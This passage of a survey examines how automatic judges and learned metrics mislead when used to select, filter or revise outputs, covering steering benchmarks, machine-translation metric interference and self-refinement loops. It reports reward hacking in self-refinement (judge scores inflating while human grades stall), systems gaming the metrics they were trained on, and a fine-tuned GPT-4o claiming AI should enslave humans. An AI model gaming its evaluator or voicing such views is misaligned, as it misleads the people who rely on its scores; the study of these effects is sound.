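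The type-token ratio did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6, but ten copies of it have 6 out of 100, a ratio of 0.06. The sock sentence has 12 out of 13, or 0.92.

This correlation uses 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, so it shows only that the ratio can identify methods that produce fluent text on average. The ratio may be much worse at comparing two individual texts. It works here because repetition was the main fault, and Macocco and colleagues caution that it may not be sensitive enough for future methods that damage fluency in subtler ways.

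They suggest that maximising the ratio as an additional objective might improve steering methods. That would be risky without another check on fluency. Shuffling the words of the sock sentence makes it nonsense but leaves its ratio at 0.92, and a list of unrelated words with no repeats would score a perfect 1. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" recur, so maximising it would favour short answers. In this study the continuations had at most 100 tokens, which limited the effect of length.

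### Damage that the three scores miss

A model can write fluent, relevant text about the right concept and still have become worse at other tasks. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that includes versions of AxBench's three scores. It also tests knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to make the model ignore its safety training. They applied it to 23 methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

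Some recent steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's composite. One is A-PSR, which learns a steering direction and adjusts the strength at every token. In one set of results for the 2-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.07, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. A researcher could reasonably choose A-PSR based on these numbers alone.

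The comparison changed when Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects with equal weights. On both models, any steering method that achieved a higher concept score than prompting also did more damage overall. The equal weights are a judgement call, since the developers of a maths tutor and a customer service bot would care about different abilities. Steering's strength can also be adjusted and can go beyond what a prompt achieves, an advantage this comparison doesn't capture well.

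The fluency results depended on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues built the steering interventions from English examples, then tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. For DiffMean, which adds a difference of averages, the gain in concept score stayed at 0.31 points, but the loss in fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods compared, 9 had larger fluency losses in the other languages, and 11 had larger losses in instruction following. A steering strength that looks safe on English prompts may therefore produce awkward text in other languages, and this would not show in the concept score.

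### Coherence as a filter

These scores are also used to decide which answers to count. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers were hostile or harmful, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called such answers misaligned, meaning that they conflict with human values and interests.

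GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

There is a good reason for the filter. Fine-tuning can damage a model's writing, and a judge may give a garbled answer a low alignment score even though the answer expresses no harmful view. Without a filter, a broken model could look like a malicious one. But a filter also changes the set of answers behind the percentage, as these made-up results for two altered models show:

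| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coherent answers | 950 | 400 |
| Coherent and misaligned | 95 | 80 |
| Incoherent, but scored as misaligned | 20 | 240 |
| Misaligned share without a filter | 11.5% | 32% |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 10% | 20% |
| Coherent misaligned share of all answers | 9.5% | 8% |

Without the filter, model B looks almost three times as misaligned as model A, mostly because of garbled answers. Among coherent answers, it looks twice as misaligned. But because so many of model B's answers are garbled, a person using it would get a coherent misaligned answer slightly less often than a person using model A. The last two rows are both correct, but a paper that reports only one of them could mislead readers. AxBench's composite resembles the last row in that unreadable answers stay in the average as zeros.

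The judge's errors also affect which answers the filter removes. The damage tests on summaries showed that a judge may lower its score for wording because of the content. If it did this with misaligned answers, the filter would remove some of the answers the study is meant to count. For example, if 100 of 1,000 coherent answers are misaligned, and the judge wrongly discards 30% of those and 5% of the others, 70 of the remaining 925 are misaligned, and the measured rate falls from 10% to 7.6%. A judge that let garbled answers through would probably raise the rate instead.

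Researchers should have people read samples of both the discarded and the accepted answers. They should also report the share of answers discarded next to the result, especially when comparing models that are damaged to different degrees.

Steering researchers also use a minimum score when choosing the strength. On tests of emotion and personality, Xenos and colleagues reported the strongest effect they could get while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stayed above 85 out of 100. This prevents a strong effect from compensating for poor writing, as it can in a composite score. But the search doesn't reward fluency above the minimum, so it may well settle on a strength that only just passes. If the judge is a few points too generous there, the chosen text will actually fall below the minimum. When Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison with other minimum scores, their method stayed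 ahead, so its lead didn't depend on the choice of 85.

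## Machine translation: selecting outputs with the metrics that grade them

Steering researchers use a judge's score to choose one setting for many answers, whereas some translation systems use a score to choose every passage they output. Such a system generates several candidate translations and uses a metric to pick one, and its developers often grade the result with the same metric or a similar one. The effects are easier to study in translation than elsewhere because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people rate the outputs of many systems, including some that select by metric.

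### Metrics trained on human ratings

COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks that predict how a person would rate a translation. Their developers start with a multilingual language model and train it further on translations with human ratings. These metrics take only the texts as input and return a number, whereas prompted judges also need instructions.

BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, and COMET also uses the source text. Other metrics, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, need only the source and the translation. Researchers call this quality estimation, and it works on text that has no reference translation.

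The human ratings usually cover meaning and wording together. In a scheme called MQM, a translator marks each error as major or minor and notes whether it concerns accuracy, fluency or something else. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) counts 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so lower totals are better. A major mistranslation and a major grammar mistake each add 5 points, so the total doesn't show which of them a translation contains.

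The mix of systems also affects which metrics researchers trust. WMT compares metrics by how well they agree with human ratings of a particular set of systems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) explains that if those systems differ mostly in how well they preserve meaning, the metrics that track meaning will rank highest. A set that differed mostly in fluency would favour other metrics.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

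Ideally, a system would output the candidate that scores best, on average, against all the translations that good human translators might write. Those translations don't exist yet, so minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the system's own candidates in their place:

1. Sample N candidate translations of the same text.
2. Score each candidate with the metric, using every other candidate in turn as the reference.
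3. Average each candidate's scores and keep the candidate with the highest average.

If u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h with y as the reference, the formula is

average(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ u(h, y), summed over all candidates y except h.

(Freitag and colleagues' version also compares each candidate with itself, which matters little when N is large.)

Suppose a system translates the French sentence "La pharmacie reste ouverte" and produces three candidates. With made-up scores, the calculation looks like this:

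| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The pharmacy stays open. | – | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| B: The pharmacy remains open. | 0.94 | – | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| C: The pharmacy is closed. | 0.52 | 0.48 | – | 0.50 |

The system outputs A. A metric like BLEURT does not take the French source as input, so the system avoids the false translation only because the other two candidates agree with each other. If the candidates had been "is closed", "is shut" and "stays open", the same procedure would probably have chosen a false one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) suspect in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that this happens in practice when many candidates contain the same fluent mistake.

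MBR also takes a lot of computation. Twenty candidates require 380 comparisons, and 128 candidates require 16,256. Reranking by quality estimation takes much less because the metric scores each candidate only once, against the source. The system then keeps the candidate with the best score.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for cases where developers build and evaluate a system with the same metric or related ones. They had Tower-v2 7B, a language model specialised for translation, write 20 candidates for each text in the WMT23 test set. They then selected outputs by MBR with four metrics: two learned metrics, COMET and BLEURT, and two overlap scores, BLEU, which compares words, and chrF, which compares runs of characters. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model produces a single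 translation by taking the most probable token at every step.

These are the results for English to Chinese, where the effects were clearest:

| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| By chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| By BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| By COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

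Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered the other three scores. According to a published conversion, a gain of more than one COMET point means people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high for outputs selected by COMET score. Selecting by BLEURT raised only BLEURT. Selecting by BLEU didn't even raise BLEU, which can happen because MBR measures similarity to the other candidates, while the final score measures similarity to a human reference.

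Language-model judges had the same problem. For Chinese-to-English translation, Pombal and colleagues selected outputs with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for judging. The average score from Prometheus rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, scored the selected translations slightly higher on average than the greedy ones (−5.99 against −6.07), so a developer who used it to check Prometheus would have concluded that the translations had improved a little.

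The effect was weaker when metrics were used to select training data instead of outputs. Pombal and colleagues selected 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, either at random or with one of three quality-estimation metrics, and trained a small model on each selection. For each metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric. But by most of the metrics, all three selections beat the random one, and selecting with CometKiwi improved every score, including chrF, which rose from 24.36 to 26.57. The improvement was therefore probably real, although we can't tell from the scores which metric selected the best data.

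### What a lower overlap score can prove

COMET's selections could have been better translations despite their lower chrF, because overlap scores penalise good paraphrases.

Freitag and colleagues had already found such a case. They sampled 1,000 candidate German translations of each English sentence, used BLEURT to select one, and had professional translators mark the errors. The selected translations had a lower BLEU score than those from beam search, the standard method at the time (29.2 compared with 34.3), but they also had a lower average error total (1.571 compared with 2.030). A human translation also had a lower BLEU score than beam search, 31.5, and its average error total was only 0.388.

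The same experiment shows how much a learned metric can overrate the translations it selects. A newer version of BLEURT scored its selections at 79.0 and the human translation at 75.6, but the translators found more than four times as much error in the selections as in the human translation (1.661, compared with 0.388). Selecting with BLEURT improved the translations, but by much less than its scores implied.

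Overlap scores also depend on the reference being right. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with deliberately damaged references. Swapping names in the references reversed chrF's order for 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, but reversed only 2 or 3 pairs for two learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-24. References in the wrong language hardly changed chrF's ranking but shifted the learned metrics' rankings. A fall in chrF is a reason to check the translations, and the check has to involve people.

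Pombal and colleagues made that comparison with human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from WMT24. They measured how far two systems differed in COMET and human scores from four others that had not used COMET. The two were a larger Tower model, whose outputs had been selected with COMET, and GPT-4, which people had rated best for this language pair. COMET overstated the Tower model's results relative to the human scores, just as it had relative to chrF, so chrF's penalty for unusual wording doesn't fully explain the distortion. However, because Tower and GPT-4 are different models, COMET may also have given Tower's style higher scores for reasons unrelated to selection.

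The competition results support the same conclusion. At WMT24, the Tower system that used MBR with COMET came first for all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not for all of them in the human ranking.

### Why a second metric is a weak check

Many researchers select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another, but the two metrics may make the same mistakes. COMET and BLEURT are built on similar models and trained on similar data, and Pombal and colleagues found that their scores for individual translations correlated at 0.75.

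A simple model shows what a correlation of that size can hide. Suppose again that a score is true quality plus error, each with a standard deviation of one point, but that the two metrics share half of their error variance. They then correlate at 0.75, as COMET and BLEURT did. If a system keeps the best of 20 candidates by the first metric, the expected gains are:

- 2.64 points on the first metric
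- 1.98 points on the second metric
- 1.32 points in true quality

The second metric's estimate is closer but still overstates the improvement by half. If the two metrics had no errors in common, the second would show the true gain of 1.32 points.

Kovacs and colleagues used human ratings to confirm the problem. They generated 128 candidate translations of each text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with one metric at a time. Human raters judged the translations selected with MetricX-QE worse than those from greedy decoding, but six other neural metrics, including versions of XCOMET and CometKiwi, gave them higher scores. COMET and BLEURT gave them lower average scores, so a developer who checked these translations with a second metric could have reached either conclusion, depending on the metric.

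A metric from a very different family is more independent of the one used to select outputs, but may be too inaccurate to help. Pombal and colleagues tested how well various metrics ranked the COMET-selected Tower system against its WMT24 competitors. Their measure compares how confidently the human ratings and the metric's scores favour one system over another, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822, XCOMET 0.820 and the overlap metric chrF only 0.596. Replacing COMET with any of the other three would not have improved the ranking, even though COMET had selected Tower's outputs.

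### Selecting by several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues tried to reduce the problem during selection. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates from best to worst, and the system kept the candidate with the best average rank. Ranks can be averaged even though the metrics use different scales, and a candidate that one metric badly overrates will usually lose if the others rank it low.

In one of their examples, a Chinese seller says that a parcel hasn't gone out yet but can ship that afternoon. Selecting with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave the same translation, in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". It reads well, but the claim about stock is false. CometKiwi and COMET scored this translation well below the greedy one, and selecting with all the metrics combined gave an accurate but slightly clumsy translation.

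Kovacs and colleagues tested the method with professional-style MQM ratings of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, ranging from English-to-German to English-to-Hausa. Translations selected by the best combination of metrics had significantly fewer errors than greedy translations. That combination used only metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including overlap scores. Selecting with a single metric generally brought no improvement, and in four cases, including MetricX on Chinese-to-English, it made the translations significantly worse.

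Selecting by a single metric often improved the wording at the expense of the meaning. On Chinese user reviews, for example, selecting by MetricX reduced the fluency error from 0.51 to 0.22 but increased the accuracy error from 1.23 to 2.36. This trade-off may explain why Freitag and colleagues found a benefit from BLEURT a few years earlier, when translation systems were less fluent and better wording could outweigh some lost accuracy. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, with fewer errors overall than the professional reference translations, so there was less to gain from better wording.

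Only one person rated each translation, and all the translations came from one old model. Combining metrics also has a limit. In the simple model above, averaging any number of metrics would increase the true gain from 1.32 points to at most 1.52, because their separate errors would cancel out, but the contribution of their shared error to the score would also grow, from 0.66 to 0.76 points. A developer who selects with every good metric also has no good metric left for evaluation.

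### Correcting the score afterwards

Pombal and colleagues' method, MintAdjust, corrects the scores of the selected translations without changing the translations. It needs translations from at least one system that didn't use the selecting metric. The developer trains a statistical model on those translations to predict COMET from four other metrics (chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX), then replaces the actual COMET scores of the COMET-selected translations with the model's predictions. If COMET is 90 but the other metrics have values that normally go with a COMET score of 87, the corrected score is about 87.

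The method needs human ratings only for testing, and Pombal and colleagues tested it on the 11 WMT24 language pairs. Across all systems, the correction made practically no difference to the agreement measure described above, which was 0.8278 for MintAdjust and 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. When they compared Tower only with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correction raised agreement from 0.678 to 0.685.

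A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866. This would be a worthwhile improvement, but Pombal and colleagues compared many variants on the same data, so the best result may partly reflect luck. The correction also doesn't remove errors that the other metrics share with COMET. Combining metrics during selection has stronger support from human evaluations than this correction does.

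### WMT25: two rankings of the same systems

The 2025 competition shows how much these biases matter when many teams optimise their systems. The organisers first published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They warned that it might favour systems that used MBR or quality-estimation reranking, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

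Kocmi and colleagues tried to limit the bias by averaging five scores. Two came from GPT-4.1 and Command A as prompted judges, and three from the learned metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. The result, called AutoRank, gives 1 to the system with the best average and the highest number to the worst. They acknowledged that learned metrics correlate strongly with one another, and that some teams had used the same judging prompt as a training reward.

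For the human ranking, most annotators marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report both rankings. These are some of the results for English to Japanese:

| System | Use of metrics | AutoRank | Human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training reward | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
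| In2x | MBR | 2.3 | 77.8 | 9–16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None reported | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| Algharb | MBR and reranking | 3.3 | 85.7 | 2–6 |
| Mistral Medium | None reported | 5.5 | 84.8 | 2–5 |

(The ranks are ranges because many differences were not statistically significant. A human translation came first.)

Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank in all but one of the language pairs. Its human results were less impressive but still good for a 7-billion-parameter model. It tied for first place on English to Korean and was the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on a version of XCOMET and a language-model judge, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest may explain the difference between its AutoRank and human results.

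Algharb is a counterexample to the warning about reranking. Its developers used both MBR and quality estimation, but human evaluators ranked it first for English to Chinese, even though several other systems had a better AutoRank. Selecting outputs by metric doesn't necessarily make a system worse than its competitors, or even lead automatic metrics to overrate it.

Laniqo, which also used both methods, did much worse. On English to Czech, its XCOMET score was the second highest of any system, at 0.608 compared with 0.574 for Gemini, but the human scores were 66.1 for Laniqo and 88.7 for Gemini. Like the human raters, both prompted judges scored Laniqo far below Gemini, so here they added information that the learned metrics lacked.

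CommandA-WMT allows a closer comparison, because the organisers also tested the general-purpose model it was based on. Its developers added preference training, MBR and a reasoning step. This table shows the original model's result followed by the adapted one's:

| Language pair | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
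| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AutoRank improved each time, but human evaluators saw an improvement only in Czech. The collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably happened because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and quality-estimation metrics usually have no information about which language the output should be in. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank for this pair but a human score of 3.2 out of 100.

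The human ranking is also uncertain, since different annotators' scores for the same passages correlated at only 0.28 for English to Japanese and 0.23 for English to Chinese. The large differences, such as Laniqo's on Czech, are much more informative than the order of systems a point or two apart.

### Reranking at WMT26

*In the Blind* (2026) reports another case of the wrong-language problem. It describes an attempt to build substitute reference translations for 16 language pairs by using reference-free metrics to choose among 80,063 machine translations. The metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations, so the selection procedure selected a lot of it. A penalty based on automatic language identification solved the problem.

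The resulting references ranked systems about as well as a human reference did. Rankings based on them had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human rankings, compared with 0.82 for the human reference. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. This comparison covers one metric and six language pairs, and most of the other quality figures come from the metrics used to select the references.

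Prompted judges may now be better than learned metrics at choosing between good translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested both on WMT25 translations with human scores. For each of about 200 texts per language pair, they drew eight translations at random. The judge compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 calls per text, and the translations were ranked by the results. The learned metrics scored each translation separately.

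| Method | Kendall's tau, Chinese | Best translation found | Kendall's tau, Russian | Best translation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned metric by tau (CometKiwi) | 0.052 | 14.1% | 0.086 | not listed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.167 | 21.7% | 0.224 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.224 | 20.2% | 0.306 | 36.0% |

Random choice would find the best of eight translations 12.5% of the time, so the learned metrics did little better than chance. They may have been at a disadvantage because some of the WMT25 systems had already used similar metrics for selection or training. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better but still missed the human favourite in most cases. Annotators agreed so little on Chinese that part of that shortfall must come from the human scores.

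Newer judges are also less sensitive to order. Reversing a pair of Chinese translations changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict 51.4% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 13.5%.

For their WMT26 entry, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each write a translation and revise it seven times, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the final output. The judging test supports using a pairwise judge, but it used other systems' translations, so it doesn't measure whether Gemini favours its own translations over GPT-5.4's. The evidence for repeated revision is weaker. In the revision test, a version of CometKiwi selected the outputs and COMET and MetricX graded them, so metric interference could account for some of the reported gain.

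## Essay revision: a loop of writing, criticism and rewriting

The translation tests by Wu and colleagues leave it unclear how much repeated revision helps. A study of college application essays tests the refinement loop more directly, because people graded every version of every essay.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its usual form. One model does every step, with a different prompt for each:

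1. **Draft.** The model writes a first version.
2. **Criticise.** It reads the task and the latest version, then writes feedback, sometimes with scores.
3. **Stop or continue.** The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a stop signal such as a high enough score.
4. **Revise.** The model reads the task and all earlier versions and feedback, writes a new version, and returns to step 2.

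Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and took the last version as the output. They wanted feedback that named the words to change and proposed a change, and this specificity made a large difference on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. Some of the largest figures are easy to misread. For replies in a conversation, GPT-4's refined version won 74.6% of comparisons and its first draft won 25.4%. The paper lists the difference between these shares as a gain of 49.2 points, which doesn't mean that 49% more replies were good. On preference tasks like this one, they used both people and GPT-4 as judges. When the loop also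 ran on GPT-4, the same model was critic and judge, so the judge wasn't held out.

The result is clearer when a program can check the output. When GPT-4 had to write text that included 20 to 30 given words, the loop raised its score from 15 to 45. On mathematics problems, its score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. The models rarely found their own mistakes there, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. The gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source could tell the model whether its answer was wrong.

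### How a loop optimises a score without training

A refinement loop changes the model's prompt in every round, which can change its output even though its weights stay the same. If the judge writes that an essay lacks vivid detail, the generator will probably add adjectives, and the next version is likely to score higher. When a developer generates several independent drafts, the judge is only used to choose the best one. In a loop, its feedback also guides the next draft, so a few rounds may exploit a weakness in the judge's scoring that independent drafts would rarely reach.

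Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats training, selection and text revision as three ways of optimising the same kind of score. A loop that revises one essay can spoil only that essay, but a loop that revises a reusable prompt can affect every later output that uses it. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

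If a judge overrates every draft by the same amount, its scores can still guide the revisions correctly, but a loop that stops at a fixed score may end too early.

### Twenty-three essays, five revisions

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 application essays from a 2019 collection, when students were unlikely to have had help from a language model. In each run, one model served as both author and judge, with a separate prompt for each role. Half of the runs used GPT-3.5 and half used GPT-4.

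The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on four criteria: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth (how well developed and unusual the ideas are), details (how vivid the description is) and style (the writer's voice). It then gave an overall score and suggestions, and the author rewrote the essay. Each run had five revisions.

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, giving four settings. Running all 23 essays in each setting took 92 runs and produced 460 revised essays per model.

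Three people graded each essay with the same rubric as the judge, so differences between their scores and the judge's can't be due to different instructions. The 23 graders were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. No grader saw two versions from the same run, so nobody could give an essay credit just for having changed.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar overall scores. As the essays were revised, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stopped rising and then fell at the last revision. Conventions was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, the human scores either stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few.

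GPT-4's scores were also too generous, but the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds too.

The result for conventions makes sense, because grammar has fairly definite rules and a corrected comma usually stays correct. It is encouraging for developers who only want a loop to fix grammar. It doesn't cover naturalness, the other part of fluency, for which style is probably the closer criterion.

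One of the published GPT-3.5 runs shows how a score can rise with little new content. A student describes a practice session that most of the choral speaking team missed. These are the judge's scores, which in this run also included originality:

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First revision | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
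| Second revision | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third revision | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first revision mostly changed the wording. "I felt a shadow enveloping me" became "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", which is arguably less vivid, but the score for details rose from 5 to 8. The judge's next criticism was that the essay needed deeper reflection. The author changed a few phrases and added two general sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

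The third revision was identical to the second, yet its score for details fell from 9 to 7, and the judge's feedback included a request for more specifics. Because the score dropped two points on an unchanged text, a rise of one or two points in a single run may also be noise.

### Does a shared history cause the gap?

Pan and colleagues ran two controls to find out why the judge's scores drifted. In one, the same model graded each essay again without seeing the earlier conversation, and these grades had no effect on the revisions. Under this control, GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human ones.

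This largely rules out GPT-3.5's general taste, including any self-preference, as the cause, because the same model didn't inflate its scores when it was given only the essay. It also counts against Pan and colleagues' suggestion that the author and judge drift towards text that both misjudge, because such text should have misled the history-free judge too. The conversation itself may have inflated the scores, for example if the judge gave the author credit for following its advice.

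The other control varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge saw. When both saw the same number, the gap between the judge and the people was clear, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Judges rewarding authors for following their advice can't fully explain this, because a judge that saw three rounds could still do that even if the author saw only one. How the history affects the gap therefore remains unclear.

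The evidence that the history has to be shared is weaker than it looks. If the gap between the judge's score and the human score varies between essays with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average gap over 23 essays has a standard error of 0.25. An average gap of 0.6 points would then be significant and one of 0.3 would not, but the 0.3-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.35 if the two settings were independent, so chance could easily produce it. Using the same essays in every setting makes the comparison more precise, but the 92 runs still come from only 23 essays of one type.

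The experiment also can't show that larger models are safer, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides size, and both are now old. It didn't test a loop with different models as author and judge. Still, grading the final version in a new call, without the conversation, takes very little compute and would have exposed the inflated GPT-3.5 scores.

### When a judge without the history also drifts

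A judge that can't see earlier rounds may still start to give scores that are too high if the loop keeps only the versions it rates well. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024), six models translated texts into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, scored their own translations, and revised them up to ten times. At each step the model saw only the latest translation or feedback. The loop accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score.

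Self-bias in this study is the average of

model's score for its own translation − true score.

Both scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. Xu and colleagues mostly used BLEURT, converted to this scale, as a stand-in for the true score. For a human check, one graduate student marked errors in 50 Yoruba translations per model, both before the first revision and after the tenth:

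| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but it was already close to the maximum of 25.

One of the Yoruba sentences is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the translation still said that the rats had developed diabetes. The human score was −11 for both versions, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

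The revisions did improve the wording. Fluency and understandability scores from UniEval, the specialised evaluation model, rose with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. This resembles the essay result, where only grammar and punctuation kept improving, although here a program measured fluency.

The rule for accepting revisions probably explains much of the growing bias, because it keeps translations that the model overrates as well as ones that are better. Xu and colleagues found similar growth without any revision. When Llama 2 7B selected the highest-scoring of its own translations, its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

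Xu and colleagues replaced the self-criticism with feedback from InstructScore, which compares a translation with a reference and marks the errors without correcting them. The translations' BLEURT scores then rose steadily, and GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two revisions. So GPT-4 could use accurate criticism that it couldn't produce itself. However, developers don't normally have a correct translation to supply. BLEURT also compares translations with the same reference, so it was likely to favour these revisions.

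Optimising even an accurate score can have bad side effects if the score leaves something out. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) studied a loop that revised tweets to get more engagement. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, the tweets became more engaging to simulated users and also more toxic. The objective didn't include toxicity, so this could happen even if the judge scored engagement accurately.

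### Loops with newer models

Later studies also find that self-criticism soon stops helping. *RefineBench* (2025) covers 1,000 problems in 11 fields and grades the answers with checklists. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising their own answers, but improved a great deal when given feedback. Reasoning models tended to keep revising aspects they had already dealt with. Without the checklist, models had trouble telling which parts of an answer still needed work.

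A second model may not solve this. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five revisions on a question-answering task and found that nearly all the new information came in the first revision. This was also true when a model revised a different model's answer, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

Good feedback doesn't always lead to a successful revision. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) used fixed rules both to write the feedback and to check the revisions, so the feedback was always correct and complete. Some revisions still failed, and the failed runs often returned to earlier versions.

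Scores rise in many loops, but often they come from the loop's own judge. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a writer model revised stories for an editor model, and the average score rose in every round with all five editors. The researchers considered self-preference as an explanation and reviewed some examples by hand. They believe the rubric reduced the problem, but a rubric didn't prevent GPT-3.5's scores from drifting in the essay experiment.

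*HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and revises them for a reviewer model. Over 12 runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Its scores for clarity rose by 2.1 points, but those for novelty rose by only 0.3. This difference is plausible, since rewriting a paper can make it clearer but seldom gives it a new idea. The reviewer at least didn't raise every score equally.

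*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review with language models as reviewers. The average score of rejected papers rose after revision, from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by language models. The revisions may not explain all of this increase, because some papers received low scores by chance and would tend to score higher on a second review even if unchanged.

Loops may still be useful for revising scientific papers. *APRES* (2026) used OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise papers for readability and impact, and the papers' predicted quality rose. A model made the prediction, but the aim suits the method because reviewers sometimes reject sound research that they find hard to follow. The strongest evidence for loops comes from tasks with a definite standard, such as using every word on a list, or from feedback based on information that the generator didn't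 have.

### When to stop

The gains usually shrink from round to round. Madaan and colleagues report these average scores for three of their tasks:

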